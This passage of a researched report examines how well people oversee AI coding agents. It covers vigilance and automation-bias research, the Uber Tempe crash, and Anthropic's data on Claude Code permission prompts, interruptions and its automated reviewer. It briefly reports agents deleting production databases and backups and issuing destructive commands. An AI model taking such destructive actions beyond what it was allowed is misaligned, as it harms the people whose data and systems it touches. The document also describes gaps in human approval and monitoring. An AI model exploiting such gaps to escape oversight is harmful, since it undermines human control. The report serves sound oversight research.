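One article on Mondaq recommends limiting agents despite this drawback. It ranks uses of agents by consequence and by complexity, which is closely related to whether a person can understand the agent's operations in time. It advises companies to start with personal productivity and internal paperwork, and to enter areas high in both only with a compelling business case and a very experienced team. This is reasonable advice for a bank considering agents that make payments, but it is less useful to a company whose competitors have already deployed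 them.

Some limits, though, leave an agent just as useful. Backups and deletion protection add expense or a little inconvenience, but the agent can still write the same code. The title of Grigorev's post puts the increase in his Amazon bill at 10%. He also judged that separate cloud accounts and approval pipelines might suit a larger team but would be excessive for a one-person project. It makes sense to adopt backups and deletion protection first, and to withhold access only where they cannot repair the harm.

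### What incident records leave out

Better incident records would show how far companies can rely on limits. For each accident, investigators would need to record whether anyone could reverse the harm, how long the repair took and what it cost. They would also need to record which limits were in place, which failed or were missing, and whether a person had approved the action. Recording near misses, in which a limit stopped the agent, would help correct the bias towards failures.

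Public databases of AI incidents do not yet supply this information consistently. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the length of the outage and mentions "significant data loss", but omits the token's permissions and the fact that Railway later recovered the data. Someone counting irreversible accidents from such summaries could easily count PocketOS among them by mistake. The SEC's account of Knight is far more useful because it traces the failure through each missing control, but the SEC had legal powers to investigate and a rule to judge the company against.

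## How well people catch rare errors in automated systems

Every position described so far requires someone to look for rare mistakes, even if only in a few risky requests or the logs. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with radar displays, X-rays and simulated cockpits.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. They missed more blips as each flight went on, despite extensive training and an obvious reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his results in 1948.

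Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which participants watched a pointer move one step around a blank dial every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every 100 moves, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for two hours without a break, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

Participants missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is smaller than people often assume. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports a fall of about 10% after 30 minutes and a more gradual decline over the rest of the two hours. A half-hour rest restored performance completely. Some participants were waiting for a telephone message, and they also improved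 sharply when it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Warning others beforehand that more skips were likely at a certain point made no difference.

A reviewer may start to miss more harmful actions for at least two reasons. Suppose she gives each of an agent's actions a mental suspicion score and refuses any action that scores above a threshold. Her scores may no longer separate harmful actions from harmless ones as well, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or she may have raised her threshold, so that she needs stronger evidence before she refuses. For example, suppose the scores for harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, and harmful actions average two standard deviations higher. With the threshold midway between the averages, she stops 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. If she raises it by one standard deviation, she stops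 50% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones.

In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of experiments and find that people's thresholds for reporting a signal often rise during a watch. Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity also falls. A 1995 meta-analysis found that it did in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that people in these tasks raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. If their threshold rises, only misses increase, and the standard calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Some people may also stop looking. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allowed for lapses of attention, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

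People also detect fewer signals when routine events arrive faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. If agents double their requests, the reviewer may have less time for each one and get worse at recognising the harmful ones.

### What rarity does

Mackworth's skips were always rare, so his test cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a long watch. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often the target appeared. Observers with no special training searched for a target, such as a tool, in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

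Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert mammographers the same set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and in a test where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the mammographers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. Since the cancers were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The mammographers were able to recognise many of the cancers they missed in the clinic.

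People miss very rare kinds of target even more often. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players caught 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for professional airport baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests in the United States, in which testers tried to get weapons and fake explosives past the checkpoint, so it reflects concealment as well as rarity.

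*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. They did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. About 140 comparisons met the paper's criteria, but fewer than half had enough data to use.

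Raising the threshold for refusing an action can be a reasonable response to rarity. In the invented example, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the higher threshold prevents about 136 needless refusals per 1,000 actions and lets through one extra harmful action per roughly 3,000. It is the better choice unless a harmful action does more than about 400 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Deleting a live database easily does, but a reviewer who has refused hundreds of harmless commands and never encountered a harmful one has experienced only the harm of needless refusals.

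Another explanation is that people's minds wander when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 members of the public, who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Both explanations could be true of the same reviewer. Their mind might wander during most of the requests, and they might want strong evidence of an error in the rest.

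Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Most of the time, this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The researchers suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem for radiologists, who seldom learn at once whether they missed something. A developer approving an agent's commands may get feedback more like that in the laboratory, since she can usually tell within seconds that the command ran and nothing broke. Each uneventful approval would then make her a little more reluctant to refuse the next request. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

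### Trusting a system that is usually right

In these experiments, people searched for targets on their own. Someone reviewing an agent checks the work of a system that has usually been right, so trust becomes a factor. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people catch automation failures. Non-pilots worked at a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, keeping the aircraft on course and managing its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the automation missed a fault. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught only 33% of its failures, while those whose automation switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught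 82%.

The automation in this experiment missed at least one fault in eight, so the participants whose automation had constant reliability overlooked failures that were fairly common. They also had two other tasks. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this setting therefore looks like a decision about where to direct attention, and a fairly sensible one if the automation seems steady and the other tasks are pressing.

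In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which they found affects teams as well as individuals.

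*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

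| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were misled least, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms wrongly. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably helped, and the comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the images alone. The researchers invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. It is unclear whether a real product would mislead radiologists more or less. Its errors would be rarer, which should make people less watchful, but they might be more obvious or more subtle than errors chosen for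 an experiment.

The radiologists received the suggestion before giving their own rating, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI system when they see its answer first. A permission prompt also shows the reviewer the agent's proposed command before she has thought about what she would do.

A smaller experiment had better results for experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI findings, some of which marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven when they saw the false finding. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine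 readers are too few to establish that experts are immune, but the results suggest that someone who knows the subject very well can sometimes ignore a false AI finding.

### Losing the skill to check

If experience protects reviewers, it matters whether they keep it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

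Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. This drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, because more cancers develop later when doctors find fewer adenomas.

The researchers could not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor did in a day. They adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline. But three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlights were missing, in which case they might recover quickly once the AI was permanently removed.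 The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. For agents, it is best treated as a warning about people who must take over from a system they use every day.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel as the human on the loop, assigned to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

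The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and kept changing its prediction of her path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator in an emergency. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

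The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and lacking adequate means to counter their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

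The 5.6 seconds would have helped only someone who was already watching. By the time the alert sounded, it was too late for anyone to act. Uber's one-second delay, like a reviewer's higher threshold, was meant to avoid needless stops, and it relied on a person to handle any real danger in the meantime. Someone with a stop button for a fast-moving agent is in much the same position as that person if the first alarm comes after the harmful action has begun.

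The operator was more distracted than most people at work, and a single crash doesn't show how often operators intervene in time. But based on Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Uber could have expected anyone who sat through many uneventful trips to lose some attention.

### When people do better

The vigilance decrement does not appear in every task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. For signals that stayed still, the decrement was small, and almost all of it occurred within 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. He also wrote that none of the studies was acceptable by his original standards.

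More demanding work can hold attention better. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals from the start. In another experiment, people who watched three displays at once began to get worse after the first signal. Reviewing an agent's code is more interesting than watching a pointer, so a developer may tire more slowly than Mackworth's participants did. But she could still miss an error because she doesn't know that a folder holds the only copy of something.

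Practice helps when the same kind of signal recurs. After several hundred practice trials, people in Fisk and Schneider's study could recognise the signal almost automatically and performed steadily throughout the watch. In other experiments, people who began with frequent signals went on detecting more when signals became rare. An agent's harmful actions vary much more than a flash or a tone, so such training might help with a few recurring dangers, such as commands that delete data without a backup, and help less with novel ones.

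Practice with the automation's failures has had more mixed results. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some trainees used an aid that sometimes misdiagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. They later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it could fail. But some of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked the evidence first, so checking didn't always prevent the error.

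Accountability can also improve checking, depending on what people must answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students work on a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the rest. Students held accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not show this benefit. This gives some support to having a named approver, provided that the company judges her on what she catches rather than mainly on how quickly she clears the queue.

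*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worst in tasks that involved a decision. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

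A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer is most valuable when she knows something the agent doesn't, as did the engineer who knew about the customer demonstration, and least valuable when the agent is better at the work. But an approval gate differs from most of these experiments because the reviewer can only refuse the agent's proposal, not replace it with a worse one of her own. A mistaken refusal usually just causes a delay, so even a reviewer who is worse at the work than the agent can slow it down without making it more dangerous. Most of the experiments also measure average accuracy. An agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 could score better than any person, and a reviewer who stopped the one wrong action would barely change the average, even if that action might have ruined the company.

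### From radar screens to permission prompts

A permission prompt pauses the action, so the reviewer doesn't face the Uber operator's problem. She also doesn't have to catch a brief signal, like the skip of Mackworth's pointer, because the prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays in view. The vigilance decrement is therefore weaker evidence against prompts than critics sometimes suggest. It applies more directly to a human on the loop, who watches a log scroll past or waits for a dashboard to change.

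Pausing an agent gives reviewers more time, but harmful actions remain just as rare. Caruso and colleagues combined experiments with and without a time limit on each search and found no reliable difference between the two. Even without a limit, people stopped early or wanted more evidence. In one laboratory experiment, observers who could correct their previous answer caught their mistakes, which suggested that they had responded too quickly. But when other researchers allowed corrections in a search of realistic X-ray images of luggage, observers still missed the rare targets. An "are you sure?" button may therefore catch accidental clicks but few other errors.

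The phone game is a worrying comparison because harmful actions also come in many kinds. Deleting a live database, publishing a password and cancelling a colleague's job might together make up one request in 1,000, but each is much rarer, so a reviewer might go years without meeting a particular one.

People can still trust an automated system too much when it pauses for them to check its work. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could examine the image themselves and still followed bad advice. People may trust agents even more, because agents explain themselves in fluent, confident language. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible for generative AI in medicine, but found no study that had tested it directly.

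Reviewers of agents also have advantages that these participants lacked. A developer can open a file, check who owns a database or run the command on a copy. Some harmful commands are also obvious to anyone who reads them, and the deletion in the list of changes that Grigorev didn't read was probably one of these. In such cases the difficulty is getting people to read the commands at all, and the visual search experiments may overstate how often people who do read them miss the harmful ones.

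The reviewer's other tasks also matter. Developers usually approve requests in the middle of other work, the condition in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency. A full-time reviewer would have fewer distractions but might know less about the project.

The research makes it hard to believe that a trained reviewer with enough time will catch nearly every rare harmful action, but it doesn't show that she will miss nearly all of them. The mammographers, perhaps the best comparison for an attentive expert, caught 70% of cancers in the clinic, where cancers were rare, and 88% when they were common. Those rates shouldn't be applied to database commands, but they are a reason to expect review to give useful, imperfect protection. If a reviewer did catch 70% of the commands that would delete a database, a company with no other safeguard would still lose the database in the other 30%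 of cases.

These findings also suggest that a reviewer would catch a larger share of harmful requests if software first removed most of the harmless ones, so that one in 20 was harmful instead of one in 1,000. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility for mammograms that AI has already sorted by risk. The gain would apply only to the requests that the software passes on.

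### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether an attentive expert can do this job, researchers would need to show the same harmful actions to reviewers under different conditions, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with cancers. One group would see a harmful action once in every 1,000 requests, and another once in every ten. A third group would know that every action was suspect and have unlimited time to investigate. If even the third group missed an action, the cause would be lack of skill or information, whereas if only the first group missed it, the cause would be rarity. Within each group, some people should only review, while others should also have their own work to finish.

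Testing how well reviewers catch rare harmful actions takes many hours because the actions have to stay rare during the test. Measuring a catch rate of about 70% to within nine percentage points requires roughly 100 harmful actions. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to check 100,000 requests, which takes 5,000 hours at three minutes each, or more than six weeks of full-time work for twenty people. If one in ten is harmful, the test takes only 50 hours, so researchers and companies will be tempted to use the higher rate.

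A company that tests its approval gate by mixing in many known-bad requests would overestimate how well its reviewers usually do, because people catch a larger share of harmful requests when those requests are more common. To measure ordinary performance, the company would have to add so few test requests that the rate of harmful ones hardly changes, and then wait months for enough results.

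## What people do when asked to approve an agent's actions

Nobody appears to have run a test long enough to cover rare harmful actions, but there are now some records of how people respond to an agent's requests. The largest set comes from Anthropic, which can count Claude Code users' answers to permission prompts.

### How often people say yes

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The company doesn't explain the increase. Users may have become more careless, but the models may also have proposed fewer bad commands.

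Even careful reviewers can have high approval rates, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses only that command approves 99.9%. Another reviewer might approve the harmful command but refuse 30 others because she dislikes the agent's approach, which gives her an approval rate of 97%. Telling which of them reviewed well requires knowing which commands were harmful.

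Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a far higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Part of the gap probably exists because a plan contains more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different library, but she has little reason to object to a request to run the tests. The 39% rate shows that people who use coding agents are willing to say no, but it doesn't measure how many harmful steps they notice in the plans they read.

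Many users have also arranged to receive fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where little could go wrong, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

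These choices limit how many harmful commands any reviewer can stop. If harmful commands are spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, even a reviewer who catches every harmful command she is asked about stops only 75% of the total. The choices also affect the 97%, because the people who trust the agent most have stopped answering prompts and are no longer counted.

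### One dangerous command each

To measure what people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

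Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may overstate the effect. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts quickly, so they may have been more common among those who had already answered 50. In that case, some of those testers would have missed the dangerous command even at the start of the session.

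Fatigue within the session also explains few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those tested early on, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" at work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment. Whatever the reason, fewer prompts would probably not have been enough to make these testers good reviewers.

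### What people catch that the software misses

A company could keep both the automated reviewer and the person, hoping that each catches what the other misses. In Anthropic's data, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked six more commands than auto mode alone.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
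|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either auto mode or the testers is enough to stop a command, together they stop 943, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stops 89.0%, so adding the testers raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers refused even fewer of the commands that auto mode allowed than their low catch rate would suggest. If their errors had been independent of the software's, they would have refused 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16, but they refused six. If every tester had seen a different command, a shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it repeated a small number, a single command that looked harmless to nearly everyone could account for most of the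 shortfall.

In this study, people made many of the same mistakes as the automated check, although the usual reason for adding a human check is that a person will make different ones. A hurried person may therefore share an agent's blind spots, as a similar automated reviewer might, at least for commands that look routine on the screen.

The six extra catches would also have been expensive in ordinary use. Suppose, using invented figures, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each command and earns £50 an hour. People would have to read about a million commands to come across 1,053 dangerous ones, which would take nearly 8,800 hours. That is almost 1,500 hours, or about £73,000, for each extra catch. Paying that much makes sense for commands that could delete a live customer database, but almost never for a command that restarts a test server. So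 even these poor results leave some room for human approval of a few very dangerous actions, if somebody can pick them out in advance.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic designed the study, published it in a product announcement and sells the reviewer that performed best. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the announcement gives no examples of the dangerous commands. The announcement's text calls the participants "professional testers", but its chart caption, which Willison reproduces, calls them "paid developers", so it is hard to judge how many of them wrote software for a living.

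The most important weakness is that the testers faced no real consequences for approving a dangerous command, which probably made them less careful than people at work. A developer who approves the deletion of her own company's database may spend the night restoring it, whereas a tester who does so in a practice environment can move on to the next task. Two other features may have made the testers more likely than ordinary users to catch dangerous commands. They knew they were being evaluated, and each met a dangerous command within a single session. A real developer might go months without seeing one, and people miss more targets when targets are rarer. The difference in stakes seems likely to matter more than these two features, but nobody has measured by how much.

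Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, but someone refusing 13.6% of all commands at random would do equally well. If the testers refused only 3% of harmless commands, which is how often Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, they refused dangerous commands four or five times as often and must have noticed some difference, even if they acted on it far too seldom. Without the rate for harmless commands, readers can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse.

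The study used clearly dangerous commands, which may also have favoured auto mode. Auto mode is good at recognising a plainly destructive command but weaker at judging whether the user agreed to it, as Ji and colleagues' stress test showed. The study didn't test ordinary-looking commands that do something the user didn't ask for, and a person might do better than auto mode on those. For example, someone who asked an agent to cancel a particular job knows which job she meant, so she might notice if the agent asks to cancel the wrong one.

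No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison accepts its result about people, and it is reasonable to accept that people catch fewer harmful commands than the software does. The testers caught 13.6% and the software caught 89.0%, so the testers could have caught four times as many and still have done much worse. We should be much less confident in 13.6% as an estimate of how often developers would stop a harmful command on their own systems.

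### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also stop an agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and compared newer users of Claude Code with more experienced ones. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

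One reading is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. They stop answering prompts about routine steps, watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours this view, arguing that effective oversight requires a person to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. Among its staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

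The less flattering reading is that experienced users mostly stop checking. The Decoder points out that even they leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That is weak evidence by itself, since a turn that goes well needs no interruption. A stronger reason for doubt is that their extra interruptions may replace refusals. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing the prompt, but after she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent instead. Nobody can tell whether experienced users step in more or less often overall unless Anthropic adds together each group's refusals and interruptions.

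In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. People who interrupt are clearly paying some attention, but mainly to whether the agent is getting the job done, so their reasons don't show whether they would notice a harmful command.

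The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have been more trusting or more skilled from their first week. Because the figures compare different people at different stages, they can't show that experience itself changed how anyone supervised.

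Independently of Anthropic, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers, and the rate stayed stable over time. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The *SWE-chat* users were early adopters who knew their sessions would be public, so they may not be typical, and Anthropic's users may not be either.

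Users corrected the agent after it had finished a turn ten times as often as they interrupted it. They pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, for example by reporting that something didn't work. These developers supervised the agent actively, but mostly after it had acted. That is fine for a faulty edit, because they can ask for another, but it doesn't help with a deleted database.

Frequent correction didn't guarantee safe code, either. Users pushed back about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code as when they had written some of it themselves. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people can correct an agent often and still miss faults that don't stop the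 program from working.

Whether this style of supervision is safe depends heavily on how many actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. If the figure is roughly right, the hypothetical fleet of twenty agents would produce about ten irreversible actions an hour, a load of about 0.5 for one reviewer.

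### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Logs record what people clicked but not whether they read the request first. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked about this in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who used coding agents, most of them through Claude Code. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. For each type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

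Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be chance. An agent's command can copy a password or delete a folder without leaving any trace in the code, so a careful review of the finished change would not reveal it.

Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, against 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. Developers who know more about agents may trust their own judgement of which requests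 are harmless, or may be more candid about their habits, so these results don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But a company shouldn't assume that briefing reviewers on past incidents will make them read the prompts.

Wu and colleagues' survey found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom make up for it by reviewing the remaining requests more closely or adding safeguards. They should do so if experienced users switch to a better kind of supervision, which is one of the two readings of Anthropic's data. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. When developers did intervene, they gave reasons much like those in Anthropic's logs. 65% had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a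 risky or destructive command.

These answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. "Without close review" may also describe a sensible glance at a familiar command. Direct observation would be better evidence, but there is little of it. Wu et al. and Mitchell et al. both draw on a study by Dhanorkar et al. of experienced developers overseeing coding agents. The developers sometimes relied on the finished output and on passing tests, and paid limited attention to the log of actions while the agent worked. This agrees with the survey and with the public session logs, in which most corrections came after the agent had finished.

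### Warnings that people stop reading

Computer users ignored warnings long before they had agents. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly outside software development, which found that people pay less attention to security warnings as the warnings repeat, an effect psychologists call habituation. The research also found that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that anyone understands it.

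Habituation threatens permission prompts more directly than the vigilance decrement does, because a reviewer can answer a prompt without reading it. After a hundred similar prompts with no bad results, she knows where the button is and what usually happens when she presses it. Habituation would explain both the testers' decline from 17% to 5% and the contrast between commands and plans, since plans come less often and differ more from one another.

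Lack of understanding would need a different remedy from inattention. A more striking prompt wouldn't help a tester who reads a long command but doesn't realise that it deletes the backups. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish her from a tester who never read the command. Researchers could easily tell the two apart by asking each person, straight after an approval, what the command would have done.

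### Testing people on their own systems

The most useful next experiment would repeat Anthropic's test on developers at work. A company would occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, on the developer's own project, and block the command whatever the developer answered. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes almost the same procedure for firms that claim human approval as a safeguard. These firms would test whether reviewers detect materially wrong proposals, and the software would intercept the proposals before they took effect. The paper also calls for evidence such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or refuse a request. If the approvals are a formality, it would treat the agent as more autonomous than the firm's policy states.

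To get comparable results, researchers would need to show each false prompt at a random time, record how often the same people refuse harmless commands, and give every command to an automated reviewer as well. Some of the commands should be recognizable as dangerous only from something the developer knows, such as which job belongs to a colleague. By showing one false prompt to each of 1,000 developers, researchers could measure the catch rate to within about three percentage points while hardly changing how rare dangerous commands are in the developers' work.

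Developers would have to agree beforehand to occasional unannounced tests, and some will object. Mitchell and colleagues, who also suggest planting known errors, warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge individual staff. An outside body that reported only group results would reduce that risk.

If developers refused 60% of the dangerous commands on their own systems, most of the failure in Anthropic's study would be due to testers having no reason to care, and prompts would be much more useful than they now appear. If they refused only 15%, a company that relied on routine prompts would have very little protection, however senior the people answering them.

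## Amazon's outages and the checks it added

Amazon added human checks after a cloud disruption in December 2025 and a run of failures on its retail site in March 2026. Its AI tools played some part in both, though Amazon and the press disagree about how much. The Financial Times, CNBC and Business Insider all drew on internal documents, and the Financial Times also relied on unnamed employees. Amazon published two rebuttals but has not released a full technical account of either episode. This is normal for the company. The Stack counts only about one complete public post-mortem a year from its cloud division, AWS.

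### The Cost Explorer disruption

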